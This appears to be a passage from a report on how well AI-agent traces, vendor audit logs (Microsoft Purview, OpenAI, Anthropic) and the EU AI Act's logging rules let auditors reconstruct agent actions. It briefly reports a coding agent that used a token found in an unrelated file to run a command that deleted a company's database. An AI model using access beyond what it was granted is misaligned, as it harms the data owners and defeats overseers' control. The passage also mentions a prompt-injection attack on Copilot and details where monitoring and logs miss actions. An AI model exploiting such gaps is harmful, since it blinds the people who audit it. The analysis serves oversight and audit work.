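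The contents of the trace also depend on how the shop's software records the search. The conventions include a separate retrieval span for searches of a document collection. The list of retrieved documents is Opt-In on that span, and each entry should contain at least the document's identifier and a relevance score, but not necessarily its text. Even with document recording switched on, a trace could follow the conventions and show only that the agent retrieved "refund-policy" with a score of 0.95. If the shop keeps the same identifier when it updates a page, the auditor still doesn't know which limit the agent saw, unless the software also captured the input of the next model call.

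Finding the limit is tedious even when the text has been captured. The messages are in JSON, a format that stores nested data with labels, brackets and quotation marks. *Inside the LLM Call* acknowledges that many products display these fields as raw JSON, "making them difficult to read". The text is also repetitive, because each model call includes everything that came before it. In the refund trace, the four inputs total 7,580 tokens, but the last one, at 2,450 tokens, contains all the others, so about two thirds of the input text is repetition.

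The share of stored text that a person needs to read shrinks as runs get longer. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps and each adds 500 tokens to its context. The last call receives about 100,000 tokens, while the inputs of all 200 calls total about 10 million. A person would have to read perhaps 1% of the stored text, but would need software to find it.

Some viewers turn the JSON into something like a chat window, with the prompts, replies, tool arguments and results in order. OpenTelemetry demonstrates one of them, the free Aspire Dashboard. An auditor without an engineering background could probably follow the refund there, but wouldn't learn that the limit in force was €200, because that figure appears nowhere in the run. They would see a customer's request, a policy page with a limit of €2,000 and a refund below that limit, so everything would look fine.

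### Authority, approval and effect

The missing €200 limit is a gap in OpenTelemetry's vocabulary that content capture can't fill. The tables for chat, tool and agent spans, as published before the move, have no field for the rule that applied to an action, the rule's version, or an approval. If an employee had clicked a button to allow the refund, the click might appear as a tool call, as a message in the conversation, or not at all, depending on how the shop's developers had built the button.

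These tables also have no field for the person on whose behalf the agent acted or for the credential it used. The agent's name and version help establish which software was running, but the first audit question also covers permission. In the PocketOS case, a default trace could have shown that an agent ran a command but left out the most important fact about it, that the agent used a token it had found in an unrelated file.

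Developers can add any field to a span, and OpenTelemetry's general vocabulary includes fields that identify a user. The shop could start recording refund.approved_by and refund.policy_version now, which would help its own auditors. But an external auditor with twenty clients would find the same information under different names or, more often, not recorded at all. The auditor couldn't tell whether a missing approver meant that nobody had approved the refund or that the developers had never written code to record approvals.

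The effect of an action is a partial exception. With content capture on, a tool span can hold the result, which the conventions define as what the tool call returned if it was successful. For the refund, that might be the word "accepted" and a payment number. The payment company could still reject the transfer an hour later, after the trace had ended. The fifth audit question also covers whether anyone can undo the change, but the tables include neither the state of the order before the refund nor the deadline for recalling the money. An auditor would have to look up the payment number from the trace in the payment company's ledger.

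### How parts of a run go missing

An auditor can also lose information that the conventions do cover, most simply when a company keeps only some of its traces. OpenTelemetry's software keeps all traces by default, but companies with heavy traffic often keep only a sample to save money.

Some samplers decide whether to keep a trace when the run begins. OpenTelemetry recommends that software supply certain fields of a chat span at that point for the sampler to use: the operation, the provider, the model and the server's address. For a tool span it lists only the operation. None of these fields distinguishes a refund of €1,950 from one of €15. Other samplers wait until the run has ended, and a common rule is to keep every trace with an error and a small share of the rest. If that share were 5%, the trace of the €1,950 refund would have only a 5% chance of being kept, since it contains no error.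 The shop could instead keep every trace with an issue_refund span, but someone would have to think of that beforehand.

Traces that are kept can still be missing text. Captured text can exceed the limits that tracing products set on the size of a field, and the conventions let software offer ways to filter or shorten the messages. The tables have no field to record that text was removed. If software cut the policy page after its first 500 characters and the policy's limit was in the fourth paragraph, a reader wouldn't see the limit and might reasonably conclude that the agent had made the number up.

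When a long run no longer fits into the model's context, many scaffolds also replace the earlier messages with a summary. The conventions define the captured input as the history provided to the model, in the order the model received it, so a trace that records the summary accurately shows the model's input. But the tables provide no marker to distinguish a summary from an original message, and the auditor has to find the original in an earlier span. If the sampler dropped that span, or the earlier messages belonged to another trace, the trace contains only the summary of those messages.

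The trace of a run that involves several agents can break into pieces. When one agent calls another on a different company's server, the two halves form a single trace only if both sides pass on the trace's identifier. Otherwise the auditor sees only a call going out and an answer coming back. A later version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* partly addresses this by separating calls to remote agents from calls to agents inside the same program. It also adds an invoke_workflow span to group several agents working on one process, though software that can't reliably tell a workflow from a single agent should leave that span out. A conversation identifier might connect the pieces, but it is Conditionally Required only when available, and applications that manage their own conversation history may leave it out. Fngi, writing in October 2026, considers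 single model calls fairly well covered and cooperation between agents still in development.

Some steps never get a span, because someone has to write code, called instrumentation, that makes each agent framework produce them. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) states that doing this for each new framework takes substantial engineering time. The project has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of the work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the resulting code. Tool calls are especially likely to be missed, because applications often run tools directly from their own code. The conventions encourage developers to add spans by hand for any tool calls that the automatic instrumentation doesn't cover. The shop probably wrote its own refund tool, so the step that matters most to an auditor, the refund,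 may be recorded only if a developer remembered to add a span for it.

A missing span looks the same as a step that never happened. OpenTelemetry's *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026) explains that an empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. It describes a workflow in which every service stays available while one data transfer silently drops events, so error rates stay low and the operator works with an incomplete view. According to Holloran, a chat span should include automatic retries, so even a visible span may show a call that failed and then succeeded as one call. An auditor would still need the payment company's ledger to test whether the refund traces are complete.

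### Proposals for recording decisions

Many agents run behind guardrails, which are checks that can block or alter a message or a tool call before it takes effect. Pull request 3233, a proposed change to OpenTelemetry's conventions, would add a standard span for guardrail decisions, but OpenTelemetry has not merged it. The later version of the conventions for agent spans lists nine standard operations, from chat to invoke_workflow, none of which is a guardrail check.

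Microsoft's own OpenTelemetry distribution includes a guardrail span very similar to the proposed one. The span should sit beneath the operation it protects, such as a model call or a tool call, and one operation can have several spans if guardrails run in sequence. Microsoft's JavaScript version can record the decision, an optional plain-language explanation, security findings and, on an opt-in basis, the content after the check.

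A span like this would help answer the fourth audit question, whether a check approved the action. The trace of the refund might then contain a guardrail span under issue_refund with the decision "allow" and the explanation "amount below limit". An auditor could read that without help, but would still need to know which limit the guardrail had used, since that limit might have come from the same outdated page.

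Phoenix, a tracing tool from Arize AI, has had a comparable span type for some time. An Arize guide in the awesome-copilot collection describes a guardrail span that holds the content being checked and the result. At least two products therefore implement the idea, but each uses its own names, and there is no shared convention between them.

slovingu8688-beep, in *Proposal*, issue 3244 on OpenTelemetry's tracker, asks for something less obvious. The existing conventions cover what an agent executed. After an incident, a company may need to prove that its agent considered an action and deliberately did not take it, and the issue argues that the lack of a standard event for this leaves blind spots in audits. It cites the traceability requirements in Article 12 of the EU AI Act. The proposed event would attach to existing spans and would not control the agent in any way.

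For the shop, such an event could show that the agent had declined forty requests above the limit before it paid this one, which would be relevant to whether it usually followed the rules. It would also be easy to abuse, since a company could generate any number of reassuring entries about things its agent hadn't done, and nobody could check them against a payment ledger. In January 2026 the issue was unassigned and still awaiting a first assessment. A label marked it as outside the area where the project's general approvers felt able to approve changes.

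### LangSmith, Langfuse, Phoenix and MLflow

Many developers view traces in products built for AI applications. Four well-known ones are LangSmith, from the company behind the LangChain agent framework; Langfuse, which is open source; Arize's Phoenix, whose field names come from a vocabulary called OpenInference; and MLflow, an older open-source machine learning platform that has added tracing.

In their 2025 versions, all four recorded the inputs and outputs of traced steps by default and gave developers ways to hide them. These products are meant to help developers improve an agent's answers, which requires reading them. OpenTelemetry leaves inputs and outputs out unless developers choose to record them. A trace of the same refund could therefore include the policy page in one of the four products but only a token count in plain OpenTelemetry, so an auditor should ask which software wrote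 the trace and whether anyone had changed its settings.

All four also let people attach comments, labels or scores to a trace. LangSmith and Langfuse can queue traces for reviewers, which is probably the closest any of the four comes to a view for non-engineers. The shop's head of customer service could go through fifty refunds this way and mark those that broke the rules, without learning to read a span tree. But people add these annotations after the run, mostly to judge the quality of an answer. If a reviewer labels the refund "approved" in March, that doesn't show that anyone had approved it when the agent paid in February.

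The export features suit analysts better than auditors working alone. In the same 2025 versions, LangSmith could copy traces in bulk to cloud storage, Langfuse could export them as spreadsheet or JSON files, and Phoenix and MLflow could return them as tables for use in Python. From such an export, an analyst could list every refund above €200 in a year, which is more useful to an auditor than a screen that shows one run at a time. The analyst would first have to extract the amounts from the tool arguments, which would be possible only if the tracing tool had captured them.

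Whether traces can be moved between products is less certain. Arize AI's *GenAI Conformance* reports that OpenInference can write its data under OpenTelemetry's field names as well as its own. It also describes a test that runs Arize's instrumentation against simulated model providers and lists which standard fields appear and which are missing. Before relying on a company's traces, auditors could run a similar test by asking for one test refund with a known amount and policy page, then checking whether both can be found in the export.

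### The case for the defaults

OpenTelemetry gives three good reasons for leaving content out: the cost of storing large amounts of text, regulation, and the need to give some people access to operational data and others access to users' data. Its position has become stricter. An older version, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, allowed software to capture prompts if users could switch capture off, and gave privacy and the size of the data among its reasons. Now software should not capture content until a user switches capture on.

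Privacy is the most serious of these reasons. Developers commonly send traces to an outside vendor, whose access controls, as Holloran notes, are probably looser than those on the company's own database. *How to Find PII and Secrets in OpenTelemetry Data* (Kröhling, 2026) describes a bank where a program had started with a password in its command line. OpenTelemetry's software for Java copied the whole command line into a field that accompanied every span, and all of those spans went to the bank's vendor, though nobody had meant to log the password. Kröhling's company sells software that finds such leaks, so it has an interest in the problem, but the mechanism is plausible. The password leaked through metadata alone, and capturing every customer's messages as well would make the exposure considerably worse.

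The cost argument is also sound. Storing the 10 million tokens of input captured in a 200-step run would be expensive for a day, and an auditor might want them for years. OpenTelemetry designed its traces for debugging, where an engineer can usually switch capture on in a test system and reproduce the fault. When traces fail as evidence, it would be unfair to criticise the debugging tool rather than the companies that have no other record and tell their auditors that everything is in the traces.

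OpenTelemetry also offers an alternative to both defaults. For production systems with sensitive or bulky data, it recommends that developers store the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, and put only a reference to it on the span. The shop could then keep its policy pages and tool arguments for six years in a store that only its auditors can open, while its tracing vendor deletes the spans after a month. The software should pass content to this store even when the sampler drops the span. The reference is then lost too, so the shop should save the trace's identifier next to the content.

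The code that uploads the messages may alter them, for instance to remove names. If content capture on spans is also on, the trace records the altered version, so an auditor reading it might see different text from what the model received. OpenTelemetry also hasn't settled how a span should refer to stored content, and its specification has a "TODO" at that point. Until the project settles this, each company will invent its own references, and an outside auditor will need someone to explain them.

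The conventions lack a field for an approval, a policy version or a credential's identifier. Engineers rarely need such fields for debugging, so they have had little reason to ask for them. Privacy and cost don't explain the gap, because each value is a few characters long and needn't contain anything about the customer. The shop could record "policy: refunds-v7; limit: 200; approval: none" on every refund span for almost nothing. With those three values and the amount, an auditor would have found the problem with this refund without reading any of the captured text.

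## Microsoft's audit log for Copilot and its agents

Compliance staff at a company that uses Microsoft 365 search an administrative audit log in Purview, Microsoft's compliance portal, and rarely open a developer's trace. The log has entries for sign-ins, email and stored files, and Microsoft adds an entry whenever a user exchanges messages with Copilot, its office assistant, or with a custom agent that a customer has built in Copilot Studio. These Copilot and agent entries identify the user and the files involved, which a default OpenTelemetry trace doesn't. But they contain none of the conversation, and outsiders have twice found entries, or parts of them, missing.

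### One interaction, field by field

Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* includes two sample records. The table covers one of them, from a chat in which Copilot read a Word document and searched the web.

| Field | Value in the sample | What it tells a reader |
|---|---|---|
| CreationTime | 14 December 2023, 02:11:55 | When the software generated the entry |
| Operation | CopilotInteraction | A user exchanged messages with one of Microsoft's own Copilots |
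| UserId | An account called "admin" | Whose account it was |
| ClientIP, ClientRegion | A network address; IN | Where the user was |
| AppHost | Bing | The application in which the user reached Copilot |
| AccessedResources | Read; Document1.docx; its web address; its sensitivity label | Which files Copilot used, and how |
| AISystemPlugin | BingWebSearch | Copilot searched the public web |
| Messages | Two identifiers, one marked as a prompt | That there was one question and one answer |
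| ModelTransparencyDetails | DEEP_LEO | A name for the model, without its maker or version |
| ThreadId | A long identifier | Which conversation the exchange belonged to |

A compliance officer could read most of this entry without an engineer's help. For the web search, however, it contains only the plug-in's name, not the query or the pages. If Copilot's answer came from a wrong web page, an auditor couldn't identify the page from this record.

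The other sample is harder to interpret. A user had a document called AboutElephants.docx open in Word and asked Copilot something. The document appears under Contexts, the field that describes where the user was, but AccessedResources is empty. Copilot may well have read the document, but an auditor can't tell from the entry.

Microsoft's newer definitions add the identifier, name and version of any agent that took part. For each file or email, the entry can now record whether Copilot read, created or modified it and whether the action succeeded. Another field shows whether Microsoft detected hidden instructions in the item. In a case like EchoLeak, the email attack on Copilot, that field could show whether Microsoft had detected the instructions in the email, which would help with a question Ezell and colleagues couldn't answer from public advisories.

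### Where the conversation is, and how long it lasts

To read the exchange itself, an auditor has to look in the user's mailbox, where Microsoft stores prompts and responses in a hidden folder that it doesn't intend users or administrators to open directly. Compliance staff search the folder with eDiscovery tools, which companies use to collect documents for lawsuits and investigations. Microsoft requires separate permissions for these tools. For Copilot Studio agents, another Purview tool "attempts to retrieve" the text that belongs to an entry, in Microsoft's words. Auditors may need other material too, since *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery*, a Microsoft blog post by davidrobbins (2026), treats prompts, responses, memories and Pages as distinct types of data.

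The company's own retention policy determines how long Copilot text is kept, and the company can set the period to zero days. If the policy requires keeping text for a year, a copy stays searchable for that year even if the user deletes the chat. A legal hold suspends deletion. Because deletion depends on background jobs that run every few days, a message can take 16 days to be permanently deleted under a policy to delete after one day.

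The audit entries expire on a different schedule, after 180 days as standard. Customers with Microsoft's E5 licence get a year by default, but only for entries from the sign-in, email and file storage services. The sample records carry the service label "Copilot", which isn't on that list, so an E5 customer would also lose such entries after 180 days unless it had created a longer retention policy. Any period over 180 days requires an E5 licence, or an equivalent add-on, for the user whose activity produced the entry, and periods of three to ten years require another add-on for the same user. A new policy doesn't extend the life of entries already in the log, so a company can't wait for a complaint before paying for longer retention.

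Microsoft doesn't charge extra for audit log entries about its own Copilots or agents built in Copilot Studio. For other companies' AI applications, it charges per record and keeps the records for 180 days. It logs nothing about these applications until the customer turns on this billing.

A company could therefore still have a conversation from two years ago but not the audit entry that listed the files used in it. This loss may matter less now, because Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* found that the mailbox copy of some chats now also contains the list of files, though staff had to decode part of the record to read it.

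### The record against the six questions

The log is most useful for the first question, for whom and with what permission the agent acted. According to Office 365 for IT Pros, Copilot can open only what the signed-in user may open, so the user's name largely establishes the permission too. The log is less useful for agents that serve the public. Microsoft lists an assigned Microsoft 365 licence among the conditions for recording a user's conversations, and a customer who writes to a shop through its website is unlikely to have one.

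The entry identifies the agent's actions and the files it read, but doesn't include the contents. It can show that an agent modified a file, but not which words changed. It can also show that Copilot read Document1.docx, but an auditor can't tell whether the text has changed since, because the published fields for a file include no version number. The refund agent's policy page had the same problem.

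A log entry includes details of a policy only if the policy blocked or restricted access. When access went ahead without restriction, the auditor can't see which rule allowed it. The log's definitions also contain no field for a person's approval. The entry records whether the action succeeded or failed, but not the file's earlier state or whether anyone can restore it.

Searching by file is also awkward. An auditor might want every conversation in which Copilot used an outdated price list. Microsoft instructs staff to export the search results as a table (a CSV file) and filter it by accessed file. A company may be reluctant to make this easier. Office 365 for IT Pros reports a warning from the law firm Redgrave that an opponent in a lawsuit could demand every file mentioned in such entries, because Copilot's use of a file suggests it might be relevant.

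### Missing entries

Until August 2025, the audit log did not properly record some of Copilot's file accesses, and Microsoft fixed this without notifying customers, according to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files*. Office 365 for IT Pros checked the fix by asking Copilot to summarise a known document, and the new log entry listed it. Customers who pay for long retention may still have entries from before the fix. If one of those entries doesn't list a file, that is poor evidence that Copilot never used it.

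In the same month, researchers at the monitoring company Datadog found a separate gap in Copilot Studio. Microsoft publishes a list of the administrative events it logs there and says customers can't turn this logging off. The researchers tested the list by carrying out some of the actions on it. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), they created a new agent, changed its settings for authentication and for App Insights (a monitoring service that can record an agent's conversations), shared it with other users and published it. They then waited 24 hours, in case some entries were slow to arrive, and searched the log in Purview.

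The log contained one entry for the agent's creation and one for calls to Microsoft's software, but none for the other four types of action.

Datadog reported this on 2 September 2025. Microsoft reproduced the fault within two weeks, rated it "important" and had fixed it by 5 October. A retest that month found all four types of entry, but in November the entries for changes to authentication and to App Insights were missing again. Microsoft announced another fix for January, and after that one of the two types appeared some of the time. On 2 March 2026, Microsoft replied that its engineers could not reproduce the problem. Eight days later, Datadog published its account, in which it described both types as still inconsistent.

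For the fifth discrepancy in Datadog's report, Microsoft decided that the event was being logged as intended and changed the documentation to match. That was a reasonable correction, but auditors who had used the old documentation would have expected entries that the software did not write.

Datadog sells tools for monitoring such logs, so it benefits when customers worry about them, but its first finding is solid because Microsoft reproduced it. The later finding is less certain. Datadog doesn't say how many times it repeated each action, and the fault may depend on something specific to its account, in which case Microsoft's engineers could honestly have seen nothing wrong. A customer would have to run the test itself to find out whether its own log is affected.

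### Testing coverage, and who should write the entry

An auditor can run the test without access to Microsoft's code. They take the published list of events, have someone perform each action at a noted time, wait, and check that the right entry appears with the right user and object. The wait matters because an auditor who searched after ten minutes would mistake delayed entries for missing ones.

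A single successful test can miss an intermittent fault. If an entry goes missing one time in ten, one test has a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one failure, the tester would have to perform the action 29 times, assuming failures are independent. Successful tests also go out of date. The two Copilot Studio events passed in October and failed in November, so a company should run its tests on a schedule and keep the dated results for its auditors.

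Microsoft notes that all logging for Copilot Studio happens in the SDK, the software library the application is built on. On the same page, Microsoft warns that a single action can produce several entries and that some channels are excluded, so an auditor who counts entries may count some actions more than once and miss others.

A log that relies on an application to report its own work will miss whatever the application doesn't report, so it is safer for the system that serves the data to write the entry. If the file store records each document it releases, an assistant can't get a document from it without leaving a record, even if the assistant's own log omits it. Railway's log of the PocketOS deletion had this advantage because Railway's software both carried out the command and recorded it. When an assistant reads copies of documents from a search index, the index serves the data and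 needs its own log.

The assistant's entry is still necessary because a file store can't record which question led to a request. With both logs, an auditor can apply Zhao's completeness test and look for reads in the store's log that have no matching entry in the assistant's log.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic export

OpenAI and Anthropic both let business customers export records of how employees use their agents. Unlike Microsoft's audit entries, these exports can include the text.

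OpenAI's logs are append-only, so new entries can be added but old ones can't be changed. For its coding agent Codex, OpenAI's *Governance* lists the prompts, responses, user, time and model. Enkrypt AI, a security company whose product reads these logs, adds that they include Codex's tool calls. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* says the logs are kept for only 30 days, so a customer that wants to keep them longer has to download them continuously. On 5 June 2026 OpenAI removed an older route for retrieving conversations, and a customer whose download broke that day had about a month to notice before it began to lose records permanently.

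Anthropic has two kinds of record. Its activity feed records who did what and when, without any text, and is kept for six years. Its session transcripts, described in Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, contain prompts, answers, tool calls and the text of tool results. Transcripts of sessions on employees' own machines are also kept for six years by default. They leave out the model's reasoning text and its standing instructions, so an auditor couldn't use them to check which rules those instructions gave the agent.

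These transcripts mark many of their gaps, which OpenTelemetry's conventions mostly have no way to do. A label shows where the software shortened a long tool result, and a marker stands in for the missing instructions. Another marker shows where the agent's software replaced earlier messages with a summary. If an employee's machine supplies an earlier answer that Anthropic can't match to anything its model produced, the transcript labels that answer unverified.

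Anthropic records these local sessions on its own servers as requests arrive, so it doesn't depend on software on the employee's machine to report them. But a transcript recorded this way shows only what the model received and returned, not what happened on the machine. If an agent asked to delete a folder and the operating system deleted only half of it, the transcript would contain whatever the tool reported back.

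Both companies list activity that their exports don't cover. OpenAI leaves out Codex sessions in which the user logs in with an API key, a developer credential, instead of a ChatGPT account. OpenAI also says on a help page that its Atlas browser "does not emit Compliance API logs". Anthropic leaves out Claude Code sessions that use an API key, run on Anthropic's cloud or go through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* adds that the export never includes the text of requests that other software sends to the company's models. Cursor is one example of such software, so the PocketOS session would presumably have been missing too.

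Audit coverage can also arrive long after a product. In March 2026, Anthropic warned on a help page that activity in Cowork, its agent for office work, appeared in neither the audit logs nor the compliance export, and told customers not to use Cowork for regulated work. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* later announced that transcripts were available. Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed* explains that the feed starts when a customer first enables it and doesn't include earlier activity. Some customers can switch it off again. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API 常见问题*, a Chinese version of its FAQ, the feed then records who switched it off and when, so an auditor can see that there was a gap and whom to ask about it, but activity during the gap can't be recovered.

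An export can miss entries even when the feed is complete. Anthropic supplies no total count or checksum to compare with the downloaded file, and it warns that customers who request the newest entries too soon can permanently miss those that arrive late. It recommends recording where each download began and ended and how many entries it contained. These records help show that a download worked, but an auditor can't use them to detect sessions that never entered the feed. For example, if an employee uses Claude Code with a company account in the morning and an API key in the afternoon, the export will contain only the morning's work. The provider's bill should also include the afternoon's usage, so the auditor could compare it with the export.

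## The EU AI Act and its two draft logging standards

Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic largely decide what their audit records contain and how long they keep them. The EU AI Act will limit that freedom for high-risk AI systems. From December 2027, companies that build these systems must make them record events automatically, and both they and the companies that use the systems must keep the logs for at least six months. The shop's refund agent almost certainly falls outside these rules, as do many other agents. Where the rules apply, the company that builds the system chooses most of what goes into the log, and the Act doesn't require a log that an official could read without technical help.

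### Duties to record, keep and hand over logs

*Article 12*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, contains the Act's basic logging requirement. A high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially since its assessment. It must also cover events relevant to post-market monitoring, in which the provider keeps checking how a product performs after selling it, and to the deployer's own monitoring of the system in use.

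All three purposes concern how a product behaves over time. An auditor usually has a question about one decision, such as why an agent rejected a particular job applicant. A log kept for monitoring may well contain the answer, but Article 12 doesn't require it to.

Article 12 lists specific log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a police watchlist. Its logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database it searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The provider of a hiring agent must work out its own list.

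In the Act's 2024 text, six more articles deal with logs or with investigations that are likely to need them.

| Article | Who has the duty | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Supply instructions that describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
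| 21 | Provider | Give an authority access to those logs when it makes a reasoned request |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for the same minimum period |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents and investigate them |
| 74 | Provider | Give market-surveillance officials full access to documentation and training data and, under strict conditions, to source code |

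The words "under its control" matter for agents because different companies may hold the logs. An employer that rents a hiring agent may never hold them, because the provider stores them. If the agent runs on the employer's own machines, the provider may have no logs. The company that supplies the underlying model may hold another part of the logs, such as the reasoning text. An authority might therefore need to make several requests to reconstruct one decision. Article 21 applies only to providers, while deployers have a more general duty to cooperate with the authorities.

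Serious incidents under Article 73 include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused, or probably caused, the incident, and normally within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers will need quick access to their logs because they have to judge the cause before they report.

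Article 73 also forbids a provider from altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes, unless it has told the authorities first. The article does not explicitly require the provider to stop deleting logs. The duty to cooperate with an investigation presumably does, but a provider that deletes logs automatically would still have to remember to suspend the deletion.

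### The delay to 2027 and 2028

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems with a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products regulated under Annex I. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the delay was to give companies the necessary standards before the requirements applied.

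Systems already on the market may be exempt for longer. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say the Act covers them only if their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The draft still gives the cut-off as 2 August 2026, the old starting date. Companies that run agents often replace the model every few months, so they may find it hard to argue that the design hasn't changed significantly.

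### Which agents count as high-risk

An agent can be high-risk because it is a regulated product or part of one, or because of its intended use. The product route covers AI that is a product such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if EU law requires an outside body to assess the product. The other route covers the uses in Annex III, which fall into eight areas according to the law firm Cuatrecasas: biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement, critical infrastructure, essential services, border control (with migration and asylum), and justice and democratic processes.

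Under both routes, classification depends heavily on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. As the law firm Arthur Cox points out, a system whose purpose matches none of the uses in Annex III cannot be high-risk by that route. Refunding customers isn't one of those uses, and the size of a possible financial loss doesn't make an agent high-risk, so the shop's agent falls outside Annex III. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database very probably does too.

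Agents sold for general office work are harder to classify. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its intended purpose. Forbidding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. Taken literally, this could make many general-purpose agents high-risk, since most can rank job applicants if asked. But the guidelines are a consultation draft and won't be binding even when final, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

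A deployer can also become a provider under the Act. If the shop took a general agent that wasn't high-risk and set it up to screen job applicants, it would change the agent's intended purpose and could take on the provider's duties, including making the system record events. The shop would then have to add logging to software it hadn't written, possibly without access to the relevant parts.

Companies can't avoid classification by dividing the work among several agents. The law firm Freshfields reports that the draft guidelines treat connected agents as one system, excluding only separable components that do procedural or preparatory work. For example, one agent might extract qualifications from CVs, a second score the applicants and a third write the rejections. According to Cuatrecasas, the Act's exemptions for minor tasks don't apply if the agents' joint output materially influences who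 gets an interview. The provider then needs logs that let someone trace an applicant through all three agents.

### How far the standards have come

The Act leaves the technical detail to standards. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, its system is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, but only once the EU has cited that standard in its Official Journal. The relevant draft for Article 12 is *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1), from CEN, the European standards committee. CEN sent the draft out for comment in May 2026 and plans to publish the standard on 30 May 2027, six months before the first deadline.

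That draft builds on an international one, ISO/IEC 24970. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* presents the version that ISO circulated for a vote in November 2025. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard supplies the technical specification and the European one connects it to the Act. Smith reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft, but it does not seem to have been published since. ISO (2026) didn't include it among the new information technology standards in its August bulletin, and *Artificial intelligence*, a page from the German standards body DIN, still lists the German edition as a project.

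Outsiders have had difficulty following this work. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how the responsible organisations develop AI standards. Even the draft of prEN 18229-1 costs money. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists it from €90.50, which is a small sum for a large provider but might be a barrier for a tenants' group or a small union.

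### Choosing the events to log

prEN 18229-1 defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, and a note adds that an expected change that fails to occur is also an event. That note could be very useful for agents. If a scaffold should have asked a manager for approval and didn't, the missing request would itself belong in the log. But the software can record a missing approval only if someone has told it when to expect one.

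The draft's examples of events include a device switching off and changes in temperature readings, processor load, prediction accuracy and data quality. None of them is an agent calling a tool, which suggests that the draft was written for other kinds of machines. A provider could easily fit tool calls into the definition, since issuing a refund or rejecting an applicant changes something, but it would have to decide for itself how much detail each entry needed.

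Both drafts make that decision depend on risk. ISO/IEC 24970 requires the provider to consider risk when deciding which events the system should detect, which of those are relevant, and which of the relevant ones to log. The hiring agent's provider, for example, might identify a risk that the agent marks down applicants with gaps in their employment, and so disadvantages women who have taken time off to have children. To notice this, someone would need to see the score, the grounds for it and the dates in the CV. The provider would therefore log those for every applicant, but might decide it didn't need to record how long each model call took.

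This is a sensible way to keep logs small, but it works badly for dangers nobody has anticipated. PocketOS's founder didn't expect an agent to find a powerful token in an unrelated file, and a provider who also didn't expect it would have had no reason to log where its agent obtained credentials. The introduction to the international draft acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. The European draft has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log. Reassessment helps with later incidents of the same kind, but anyone investigating the first one still has only what the provider thought to log beforehand.

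prEN 18229-1 narrows the choice further by defining harm as injury to health or interference with fundamental rights. Damage to property counts only when it can lead to one of those. Deleting a database of hospital appointments might qualify, but deleting one of rental bookings probably would not. A provider that followed the draft closely could leave out events that affected only someone's finances, which are the ones commercial auditors most often ask about.

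### What an entry contains

The international draft groups the events that can trigger a log entry into three categories. The first is events during operation, including software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, and a user's request and its outcome. The second is findings from automated monitoring, such as unwanted bias or "model drift", a change in the model's performance over time. The third is human oversight, which covers interventions by users or operators, according to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE.

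If these headings applied to the refund agent, the €1,950 payment would not trigger an entry as an error or an attack, but the customer's request and its outcome should both produce entries. That is better than searching a trace for failures. According to VDE, the required information consists largely of details about errors, such as codes, severity, retries, fallbacks and recovery steps, along with times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. The error details are less helpful here because an agent that follows an outdated policy page produces no error code.

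A log that follows ISO/IEC 24970 can contain more. The draft states that a log "can" include inputs, outputs, decisions, and the acquisition and use of stored or external data, which would cover the policy page. In standards, "can" expresses a possibility, as a note in the European draft confirms, while "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

Measured against the six audit questions, a log that followed the drafts would probably identify the user, the request and the outcome. The provider's risk analysis would determine whether it also contained the information behind the decision. An entry about a manager's intervention would help answer the question about approval, but the drafts don't list the version of the rule in force among the log's contents. They put recovery steps among the error details, so the log might not record how to undo an action that was wrong but ran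 without an error.

The drafts cover completeness better. prEN 18229-1 defines integrity as both accuracy and completeness, and the international draft requires the technical documentation to specify, where applicable, how the system handles failures such as a full log memory. An auditor could use that documentation to check whether the system stops, overwrites old entries or keeps running without logging.

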